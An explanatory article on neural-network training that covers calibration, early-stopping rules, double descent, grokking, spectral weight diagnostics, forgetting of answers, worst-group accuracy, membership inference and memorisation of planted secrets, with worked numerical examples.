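Berta and colleagues also tested the method on tables that mix data types, such as numbers and categories. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by the ordinary loss gave the earliest checkpoints on average, while choosing by the adjusted loss or by accuracy gave later ones. Choosing by the adjusted loss helped on most of these data sets, but choosing by accuracy often gave a poor loss even after temperature scaling. Results were noisy on smaller data sets, and the advantage of the adjusted loss became clear at about 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation.

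They fitted the temperature and measured the adjusted loss on the same validation examples, which could make the loss look too low. Splitting the validation set into five parts, so that no example helped to set its own temperature, worked about equally well. With only a few hundred validation examples, the split may be worth the extra work.

Selecting a model by its accuracy first and correcting its probabilities afterwards has some theoretical support. In a mathematical model of overparametrised classifiers, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found that choosing the regularisation strength by error rate, then applying temperature scaling, gave the best test error and very good calibration.

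Refinement doesn't always improve for longer than calibration. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with varying amounts of regularisation. When most features were about equally informative, calibration was usually best at stronger regularisation than refinement was, a pattern similar to that in image classifiers. When only a few features were informative, the order reversed. In that case, the model with the lowest ordinary loss may already have lost some of its ability to separate the classes.

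### A run in which both measures got worse

Rising validation loss can also accompany a real loss of accuracy. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, trained a network with six convolutional layers for ten epochs, numbered from 0 to 9, and used 5,000 images for validation. These are three of the epochs:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
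|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6631 | 0.7718 | 73.67% |
| 6 | 0.4052 | 0.7733 | 74.77% |
| 9 | 0.1598 | 1.1255 | 73.60% |

Accuracy was almost the same at epochs 4 and 9, but validation loss was 46% higher at epoch 9. Overconfidence probably explains much of that increase, as Erkek and colleagues suggest. However, accuracy fell by 1.17 points between epochs 6 and 9, which means about 60 more images were misclassified. Temperature scaling might undo much of the rise in loss, but it would not correct those mistakes.

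The fall in accuracy could partly be chance. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.87 points, so the fall is 1.3 standard errors. In a paired comparison, the fall would exceed two standard errors if fewer than about 850 of the 5,000 images had switched between right and wrong. We can't check this because the published log doesn't include predictions for individual images. Epoch 6 was also the best of ten epochs, so its score probably slightly overstates its true accuracy. Still, epoch 9 is worse than epoch 6 on both measures, so there is no reason to prefer it.

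Erkek and colleagues advise stopping near the lowest validation loss rather than at a later epoch with similar accuracy. Choosing strictly by lowest loss would favor epoch 4 over epoch 6, even though epoch 4's loss is a negligible 0.0015 lower and its accuracy is 1.1 points lower. Epoch 6 is the better choice unless a paired comparison shows that its higher accuracy is noise.

### Which measure to trust

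If people will only use the network's top choice, they should rely on held-out accuracy, or on a measure that reflects how serious the network's mistakes are. A rise in validation loss is then no reason to reject a checkpoint whose accuracy is as good or better. This applies to an app that names plants and to a language model that only has to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. When two checkpoints have nearly the same accuracy, the temperature-adjusted loss is a sensible tie-breaker, because it uses more information from each validation example than accuracy does.

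If people will use the model's probabilities, developers should compare checkpoints by the validation loss computed on the probabilities those people will receive. This is the adjusted loss if the developers can apply a temperature before deployment, and the ordinary loss if they can't. In the invented example, checkpoint 2 is the better choice with a temperature adjustment, and checkpoint 1 is better without one.

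Some yes-or-no decisions also depend on the probabilities. Suppose a clinic sends patients home if the network predicts less than a 5% chance of disease. Checkpoint 2, which is 92% accurate, predicts a 1% chance for everyone it labels healthy, so the clinic sends all of them home. If its "healthy" and "diseased" labels are wrong equally often, 8% of the patients sent home have the disease. Temperature scaling raises the predicted chance for everyone labeled healthy to 8% without changing the network's accuracy, so the clinic keeps them for further tests.

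Temperature scaling corrects probabilities only for data like the examples used to fit it. Mukhoti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the method doesn't keep a network calibrated when the data change, and Berta and colleagues note that fine-tuning can undo good calibration. After either change, developers need new labelled examples to recheck the probabilities.

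## Deciding when to stop training

Developers also use a validation measure to decide when to end a run or which of its checkpoints to keep, a practice called early stopping. This is easy on the textbook curve, where the validation loss falls to a single minimum and then rises. But real curves rise and fall many times, and a few improve again long after any ordinary stopping rule would have ended the run.

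### Stopping rules

Most training software offers a stopping rule based on patience. With a patience of three, the run ends after three checks in a row without a new lowest validation loss, and the program returns the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping* (1998), compared three other kinds of rule. One uses the "generalisation loss", which is the percentage by which the current validation loss E(t) exceeds the lowest one so far:

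GL(t) = 100 × (E(t)/E_best − 1).

One rule stops training when the generalization loss (GL), the percentage by which the current validation loss exceeds its lowest value so far, passes a threshold. A variant divides GL by a measure of how fast the training loss is falling, because a network that is still learning quickly may recover from a rise in validation loss. A third rule stops training once the validation loss has risen at several checks in a row, regardless of the size of the rises.

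Here is an invented run with one check per epoch:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| GL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks since lowest loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a patience of three, this run stops after epoch 7 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 4, which has a loss of 0.43. With a GL threshold of 5, it stops at epoch 6 and returns the same checkpoint. Both rules stop the run before epoch 9, when the loss reaches 0.40, which is 7% lower. With a patience of four, the run would have reached epoch 9. It would also have done so under a rule that stops after three rises in a row, because the loss fell slightly at epoch 7. But at epoch 7 nobody could have known that the loss would keep falling.

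Prechelt tested 14 versions of the three kinds of rule on 1,296 training runs. The runs covered 12 real problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each, 12 network designs and three ways of splitting each data set. Prechelt applied every rule to every run, so no rule benefited from luckier starting weights. The table shows five of the 14 rules, with time and error relative to the rule that stops when GL exceeds 2. The last column gives the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest validation error of all 14.

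| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rises in a row | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL above 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| Four rises in a row | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL above 5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| Eight rises in a row | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest stopping rules gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest, but training took about four times as long. No kind of rule was much better than the others. In one of Prechelt's runs, the validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% below the error from stopping shortly after a minimum at epoch 45.

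These networks had at most 32 hidden units, so the exact trade-off may not apply to modern ones. Prechelt also found that the GL rules did badly on a problem about buildings, which included the only data set with a chronological split.

Early stopping also gains little when the number of examples is large, even if one knows the best moment to stop, as Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in 1995. Their analysis assumes that the network can represent the true distribution.

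### Stopping a run or choosing a checkpoint

A developer with enough computation for the full run doesn't need a stopping rule. The program saves checkpoints throughout, and the developer picks one at the end. In the invented run, this finds the checkpoint with a loss of 0.40. This method uses extra computation after the best checkpoint and gives a slightly optimistic score. Stopping rules save computation, so they make most sense when someone is trying out many settings and will drop most of them.

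The learning-rate schedule complicates both approaches. Many schedules lower the learning rate smoothly to near zero at a planned final epoch. With the common cosine schedule, the rate at epoch 40 of a 100-epoch run is still about 65% of its peak. At that rate the weights still fluctuate, so the loss is usually higher than it would be at the end of a run scheduled for 40 epochs.

Suppose the validation loss is 0.50 at epoch 40 and 0.43 at epoch 100. Some of that improvement may come from the lower learning rate late in the schedule rather than from the 60 extra epochs. To find out how much, the developer can train a second network on a complete 40-epoch schedule. Another option, which uses less compute, is to copy the checkpoint from epoch 40 and lower its learning rate to zero over a few epochs. If the copy reaches 0.44, most of the extra training was unnecessary.

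For the same reason, a patience rule works poorly with a smooth learning-rate schedule. If the rule stops the run at epoch 40, the developer gets a network that hasn't benefited from the small steps at the end of the schedule.

A stopping rule can also fail because of flaws in the measure it uses. For example, a rule based on the plain validation loss will stop training too early if that loss rises only because the model is becoming overconfident.

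### Double descent over training time

Test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again during a single run, while training loss falls throughout. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, after the similar pattern in test error as model size increases.

Nakkiran and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, after giving 20% of the training images a wrong label. The test error of large networks fell, rose and fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set, had the usual U-shaped curve and did best when stopped early. The test error of small networks kept falling.

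The wrong labels seem essential in at least some of these cases. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reproduced epoch-wise double descent with noisy labels. When they repeated the training with clean labels, test accuracy didn't dip, so there was no second descent.

One explanation is that networks learn different parts of the data at different speeds. They learn easy patterns first, then wrong labels and difficult but real patterns at the same time. In this invented example, test error is the sum of two parts:

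| Epoch | Error from difficult patterns not yet learned | Error from memorised wrong labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 100 | 18% | 6% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 8% | 16% |

Between epochs 10 and 100, the error rises because the network memorises wrong labels faster than it learns difficult patterns. It learns those patterns later. If it learned both at the same rate, the error would not rise.

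Stern and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Most of the training examples that their networks were still memorising during the recovery had correct labels. That is weak evidence on its own, since correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones. But the test images that the networks began to classify correctly during the recovery were often not the ones lost during the dip. The networks had got most of these images wrong until then, which fits the idea that they were learning something new.

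To study the network's last layer separately from the earlier layers, Chou and colleagues trained a new last layer on the features that the earlier layers produced. It was more accurate on clean labels than the network's own last layer, so the features were better than the network's predictions suggested. The features also got worse while test accuracy was falling. During the recovery, wrong labels increasingly drove the changes to the last layer. These findings describe the damage well, but unlike Stern and colleagues' account, they don't explain why test accuracy recovers.

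With any ordinary patience setting, early stopping would end a run during the long rise that Kubo and colleagues saw in their largest network. Training longer doesn't guarantee a second descent, since their smallest network never recovered. Someone who suspects wrong labels would spend their time better correcting them than waiting.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then generalises. Power and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fill in missing entries in tables of mathematical operations. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. With half of the table as training data, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy hardly moved until about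 step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up.

Any of Prechelt's rules would have stopped this run before it was 1% complete. The curves may also give no sign that grokking is coming. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that training and test loss cannot predict it.

Weight decay strongly affects the delay. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113, using five optimisers with three seeds each. With weight decay, all 15 runs grokked after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Without it, none grokked within 50,000 steps, and test accuracy never exceeded 27%.

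*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports how the delay depends on the strength of the weight decay. The networks learned modular addition and multiplication together, and these are the average steps until they grokked addition:

| Weight decay | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 |
| 0 | never |

Once the network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, and weight decay is the main thing still changing the weights. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the optimiser multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. A weight that the training data no longer support therefore shrinks as e^(−ηλt) over t steps, and the time this takes is proportional to 1/λ. In these results, the weight decay times the number of steps is roughly constant for weight decays from 0.5 to 0.1, between about 8,100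 and 9,800. At 1.0 the product is 13,333, so something else must limit the speed there.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A network's weights can change in some directions without changing its outputs on the training data, so the training loss can't control the weight in those directions, but weight decay can. In nine configurations with three seeds each, the amount of weight left in those directions at the end of training perfectly separated the runs that grokked from those that didn't. Several learning rules that don't follow the gradient of the loss kept weight there, and networks trained with them fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs.

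Grokking doesn't strictly require weight decay, though. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without it, while the overall size of their weights kept growing. So shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation.

Whether a network groks can also depend on how the data is split. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), a network trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with a random split, but not when symmetric pairs of sums always stayed on the same side of the split.

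Improvement during the long delay may be gradual even though test accuracy jumps. Chou and colleagues measured how cleanly a network's internal features separate the right answers. They projected the features onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and recorded how many a linear classifier needed to usually tell the answers apart. That number fell throughout training. Depending on the task and network, about 5% to 50% of the total fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. The measure might one day show that a flat run is worth continuing, but Chou and colleagues say everyday use still requires a version that takes less computation.

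### Grokking outside small algorithmic tasks

Ordinary image classifiers don't usually grok. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data only by greatly increasing the initial weights, and that known studies that skip this step report normal generalisation.

Large initial weights let a network fit the training data with relatively small weight changes. Its early layers stay close to their random starting values, so they don't learn useful features until much later.

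Chou and colleagues examined a well-known example of a delayed rise in test accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The recipe multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Unlike in the arithmetic tasks, the network's features were getting worse before test accuracy rose. The network's final test accuracy was about 80%, whereas an older method, the support vector machine, reaches nearly 98%. The delay disappeared when Chou and colleagues used normal initial weights and the full training set, so in this case the long training only repaired damage that the recipe had done.

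Grokking does occur in larger transformers when the data follow exact rules. In one test, an eight-layer transformer has to combine two facts from an artificial set about 2,000 entities into a third, much as someone who knows who Ann's sister is and where that woman works can say where Ann's sister works. The transformer first memorises the combinations in its training set and later gets unseen ones right. This task is closer to language than modular addition is, but every answer still follows from a fixed rule, which isn't true of photographs or ordinary text.

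### Collapse after grokking

A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if training continues. Prakash and Martin first reported this in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and called it "anti-grokking".

Their main experiment used a three-layer network, 1,000 MNIST images, initial weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and fell to about 50% by 10 million steps, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. At five steps per epoch, 10 million steps is 2 million passes through the same images, and very few people train for nearly that long.

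Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe accuracy as falling "back to chance", but the drops they report are smaller. Chance is 10% on MNIST and less than 1% in modular addition, where average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. These losses are still large, and they fit the strictest definition of overfitting because an earlier checkpoint in the same run was better.

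A small amount of weight decay largely prevented the collapse on MNIST. Accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time. The MNIST experiments all used AdamW, which can keep taking sizeable steps even when gradients are tiny, so they can't show whether a different optimiser would lead to the same collapse.

### Warning signs in the weights

Prakash and Martin also claim that one can detect the collapse from the weights alone, without validation data. This would help people who download a finished model and don't have its training history.

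The method relies on random matrix theory. The weights of one layer form a table W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer responds to different combinations of its inputs. If the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ², nearly all eigenvalues would lie between

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

For the first layer of the MNIST network, N is 784 and M is 200, so the range is about 0.25σ² to 2.27σ². Eigenvalues outside it are a sign of structure in the weights.

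One proposed signal is the shape of the spectrum. In trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as λ^(−α). According to the theory behind WeightWatcher, the software that Prakash and Martin use, a layer is at its best when α is about 2 and overfits when α is lower. The evidence from grokking is mixed:

| Average α | Before grokking | At peak test accuracy | After collapse |
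|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The exponent α fell below 2 in one collapse and rose well above it in the other. In modular addition, the collapsed network is almost indistinguishable from one that hasn't grokked yet. Other researchers have seen part of the pattern. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) reports that α moved towards 2 on modular addition after the network had fitted its training data.

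Prakash and Martin rely more on a second signal, which they call "correlation traps". They randomly shuffle all the weights in a layer and compute the eigenvalues again. Shuffling destroys any learned arrangement, so the eigenvalues should fall within the random range. A trap is an eigenvalue that still lies clearly above that range. Shuffling preserves only the values of the weights, so a trap must come from something abnormal in those values. A single weight can cause one if it is large enough, which in the first MNIST layer means about 42 standard deviations from zero.

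In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Prakash and Martin found almost no traps before or during grokking in three tasks (MNIST, modular addition and the combined facts), but many during the collapse. Training accuracy is high and test accuracy is low both before grokking and during the collapse, so the number of traps distinguishes these two stages.

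It is less clear that the traps cause the damage. Prakash and Martin continued training a collapsed MNIST network while removing its traps, and test accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.5%, compared with 50.8% after ordinary training. But editing the largest weights instead raised it to 58.9%, so a much cruder change gave more than half of the benefit. Traps also appeared in the network with weight decay, whose accuracy hardly fell. Prakash and Martin distinguish harmful traps from useful and inert ones, but the only sure way to tell them apart is to remove each one and measure the test error, which requires the labelled data that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

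They also found traps in two large language models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but haven't tested whether these do any harm.

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) gives the clearest reason for caution about the exponent α. Loftus trained networks on MNIST with 21 different amounts of label noise, and α in one layer accounted for 98% of the variation in test accuracy. Loftus then kept the labels clean and varied the network size, learning rate and weight decay across 180 configurations. In these networks, α accounted for only 17% of the variation, slightly less than the total size of the weights did. All these networks were fairly accurate, which made prediction harder. Still, α seems to be more a detector of bad labels than a general measure of overfitting. Memorising random labels also raised α in Loftus's experiments, whereas WeightWatcher's theory associates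 overfitting with a low α.

There are other reasons to doubt a universal threshold. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) derives a best tail shape that depends on the layer's proportions. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) reports a Simpson's paradox among contest models, where a trend within groups of models changed when the groups were combined. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a different spectral signal as a sign of grokking, but notes that it also appears in networks that never grok.

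The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes monitoring α at each checkpoint during one stage of a language model's training. This is a reasonable extra check, but anyone who has a validation set should trust the validation results over the spectrum.

### When to extend a run

The right response to a flat validation curve depends on its cause. If the learning rate is still high, the developer should finish the schedule before judging the run. If the schedule has finished, the curve may be flat because the steps have become tiny. More epochs at that learning rate will change almost nothing, so a useful extension requires raising the rate and decaying it again, which will probably increase the loss at first.

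When the training loss is still falling and validation accuracy is rising slowly, a modest extension is reasonable. Adding half the original number of epochs takes 50% more computation, and Prechelt's results suggest that the gain will usually be small. If the training loss is already close to zero and the validation curve has been flat for a long time, training with more data or stronger weight decay is a better use of the same computation.

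Waiting for grokking takes much longer. In the example from Power and colleagues, validation accuracy took about a thousand times as many steps to rise as training accuracy did. At that ratio, a run that fits its training data after an hour would need about six weeks to generalize. Waiting that long might be worthwhile for a small network if an exact rule generates the data, training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is poor. Even then, raising the weight decay first could make the wait several times shorter. A photo classifier stuck at 80% accuracy doesn't meet these conditions, so grokking is no reason to keep training it.

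If validation loss is rising and accuracy is falling, the earlier checkpoint is the one to keep. Continuing to train in the hope of a second descent makes sense only as an experiment, for example when many labels are wrong, nobody can correct them, and the run takes little compute.

Before extending a run, the developer should write down how long the extension will last and which checkpoint will count as the result, normally the last one. A paired comparison with the old checkpoint then shows whether any gain is likely to be more than luck. To recommend longer training in general, the developer would need to see a similar gain with several seeds and compare the extended run with a fresh run that uses the same total computation on a single complete schedule.

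## Forgotten groups and memorised examples

Two checkpoints with similar accuracy can get different validation examples right, so a network may start getting many examples wrong that it used to get right, even while its accuracy rises. An average can also hide a group of examples on which the network does badly, or a few training examples that it has memorised in full.

### Test examples that the network forgets

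Let F be the share of test examples that an earlier checkpoint gets right and the final one gets wrong. Stern and colleagues call this the forget fraction. If L is the share that changes from wrong to right, then

final accuracy = earlier accuracy + L − F.

Of the 2,000 test images in the invented example, the final network A gets 36 wrong that checkpoint C got right (F = 1.8%) and 24 right that C got wrong (L = 1.2%). If A had corrected 60 of C's errors instead of 24, its accuracy would have been 1.2 points higher than C's, but it would still have gotten the same 36 images wrong.

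Stern and colleagues call such losses "local overfitting". They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet. All the networks forgot some test images, even when test accuracy kept rising. On ImageNet, the forget fraction was higher for larger versions of one network, although their accuracy was about the same. On CIFAR-100, it was much higher when the network was trained on only a tenth of the images. We would expect both patterns if forgetting is a form of overfitting.

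Some forgetting is noise. Suppose a network is unsure about 8% of the images and has an even chance of getting each one right at any checkpoint. Then F and L will both be about 2% between any two checkpoints, although the network has neither learned nor lost anything. Noise can't explain all the forgetting that Stern and colleagues found, because the network had classified many of the images it finally got wrong correctly for much of training.

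Developers can check for this with the predictions they saved at each checkpoint. For example, they could count an image as forgotten only if the network was right at eight or more of ten chosen earlier checkpoints and wrong at all of the last five. If the network had an even chance of being right about an image each time, the image would meet this condition less than 0.2% of the time. Developers can then check whether the forgotten images share a class, a camera or a type of background.

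### Recovering forgotten answers

Stern and colleagues tried to recover these answers by combining checkpoints. They take the checkpoint with the highest forget fraction, average its predicted probabilities with those of its two neighbours, and blend the result with the final network's probabilities. They set the weights of the blend using validation accuracy. They then look for another checkpoint that corrects the remaining mistakes, and repeat this until accuracy stops improving.

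The table compares the test accuracy of a single network, a combination of evenly spaced checkpoints, and a combination chosen by forgetting. The single network is the checkpoint that performed best on the validation set.

| Data set | Network | Single network | Evenly spaced | Chosen by forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.9% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
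| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 82.9% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet | MaxViT-T | 82.5% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The method beat the single network every time, by 0.5 to 3 points. That alone doesn't prove the networks had lost useful knowledge, because averaging several different classifiers often helps by cancelling some of their mistakes. Compared with using evenly spaced checkpoints, which is a fairer test, choosing checkpoints by forgetting was about a point better in four cases and made almost no difference in the other two.

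The gains were larger with wrong labels. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 63.4%.

Combining networks means running several of them for every prediction. To avoid this, Stern and colleagues trained one new network to imitate the combined probabilities. It was even more accurate than the combination, scoring 80.3% on CIFAR-100 and 70.0% on TinyImageNet. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is simpler, but it gave no improvement on these two data sets when the labels were clean.

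### Forgetting in language models

Language models also lose correct answers during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a model whose score on a set of olympiad problems rose from 42.5% to 56.6% after fine-tuning. The model stopped solving 9.2% of the problems, so it must have started solving another 23.3%.

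They also fine-tuned three models themselves, using two training methods, and saved eight checkpoints per run. Depending on the run and the benchmark, the model answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions correctly at an earlier checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one.

The highest figures are weak evidence of forgetting because they come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. A model that made new random guesses at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.75⁸) and 25% right at the end, so it would appear to have forgotten 65%. The model with the 56.1% figure finally scored 25.3%, which is about chance. On two mathematics benchmarks, where lucky guesses are less likely, the figures ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%.

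Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for guessing. If a model guesses evenly among k options when it doesn't know the answer, there are k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one. A model with accuracy a therefore owes (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its score to luck. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

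Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no answers change from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%, the correction is 2%, and the result is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The correction is often too small because it assumes that lucky guesses turn wrong no more often than other answers do. For example, a model might score 80% before and after fine-tuning, with no change in which questions it can answer without guessing. About 6.7% of its first answers were lucky guesses. If it guesses again on those questions, three quarters of the lucky guesses turn wrong, so raw forgetting is 5%. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, leaving 3.7% of apparent forgetting when the true figure is zero.

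Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. The largest losses were often on questions about culture and factual knowledge, while performance on mathematics and logic often improved. Merging models did not reliably prevent the losses.

A forgotten answer may still be recoverable. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models' outputs changed quickly, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

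### Groups that the average hides

A network can also do badly on one kind of example throughout training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied tasks with a misleading shortcut. For their Waterbirds data set, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network can often get the right answer from the background alone. The smallest group, waterbirds over land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

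An ordinary network reached 100% training accuracy on every group, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, where the network had to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, the third task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average accuracy there was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

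Such a failure would barely show up in a validation curve. If a group makes up 1.2% of the validation set, as waterbirds over land do in the training set, 60% accuracy on that group adds only half a point to the average error. A random validation set of 1,000 images would contain about 12 from the group, and the standard error of the group's accuracy would be 14 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 96 images, so developers may have to collect extra examples of rare groups.

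Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training objective | Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Average loss | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 37.8% | |
| Average loss | Early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
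| Worst-group loss | Standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Worst-group loss | Strong weight decay | 84.6% | 86.7% | |
| Worst-group loss | Early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the new objective helped on Waterbirds but hardly anywhere else. Once a network fits every training example, the training loss is close to zero for all groups, so the objective has little left to reduce. Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the network gets some training examples wrong. When it is trained to minimise the average loss, those errors fall mostly on the rare group, which minimising the worst group's loss prevents. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but stronger weight decay did not.

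Improving worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy somewhat, to 93.2% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 81.4% on MultiNLI with the new objective and early stopping. The method also requires developers to know the groups in advance and to label each training example with its group.

A group's generalisation gap can be misleading. The ordinary Waterbirds network that stopped early had almost no gap on its worst group, with 7.1% training accuracy and 6.7% test accuracy. Full training widened the gap to 40 points but also raised test accuracy to 60.0%. Early stopping is therefore not a safe way to fix poor accuracy on a group unless the training objective also protects that group.

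Methods that raise average accuracy could also widen differences between groups. Stern and colleagues tested their combined checkpoints on standard fairness benchmarks and found no such harm.

### Guessing which examples were in the training set

A generalisation gap also affects privacy. If a hospital trains a network on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. Guessing whether an example was in the training set is called membership inference.

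Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attacker's success with a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a random training example or a new example from the same distribution. The attacker can query the network and must guess which it is. The attacker's advantage is

2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1,

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing.

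In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "training example" whenever the network gets the label right. Suppose the network has 0% training error and 8% test error. The attacker is right about every training example but only 8% of new ones, because the network labels the other 92% correctly. The average is 54%, so the advantage is 0.08, which equals the generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues proved that this equality holds in general for 0-1 loss.

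Better attacks can use more than the label. In regression, suppose the errors follow a bell curve that is twice as wide on new data as on the training data. An attacker who knows both widths can guess "training example" whenever the size of the error is below a threshold. The best threshold gives an advantage of 0.32, so the guess is right 66% of the time.

A gap is therefore enough to give an attacker some advantage, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary. In their proof, a dishonest developer alters the training algorithm so that the model gives prearranged answers to secret queries derived from the training examples. An accomplice can then identify almost every training example, although the gap barely changes. A small gap therefore can't guarantee privacy, though the proof doesn't show that ordinary training leaks in this way.

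### What a small gap can conceal

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition of memorisation for single examples. The memorisation score of a training example is

P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it),

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. On average over training sets, the mean score equals the expected generalisation gap. A gap of 8 points could therefore mean that the network has fully memorised 8% of the labels, or that every example has a score of 0.08. In a training set of a million examples, 100 fully memorised ones add only 0.01 points to the gap.

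Computing the score exactly would require retraining without each example in turn. Training 100 networks on random halves of the data gives an estimate with less computation. For each example, about 50 of the networks are trained with it and 50 without it, so the standard error of its score is at most about 0.1.

For models that generate text, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a more direct test. They inserted a made-up secret, such as "The random number is 281265017", into the training text. After training, they ranked all one billion possible nine-digit numbers by the probability that the model gave them in that sentence. The secret's exposure is

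log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret).

Exposure is about 30 if the secret ranks first. A number that was never in the training text has a 1 in 8 chance of an exposure of 3 or more, and a 1 in 256 chance of 8 or more.

Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on part of a collection of financial news. When they used a tenth of the text, the secret's exposure rose from 3 after one epoch, weak evidence of memorisation, to 8 after three epochs, much stronger evidence. When they used a twentieth, test loss reached its minimum at epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure climbed quickly until the same epoch and then stopped rising, and the secret already ranked first by the time test loss began to rise.

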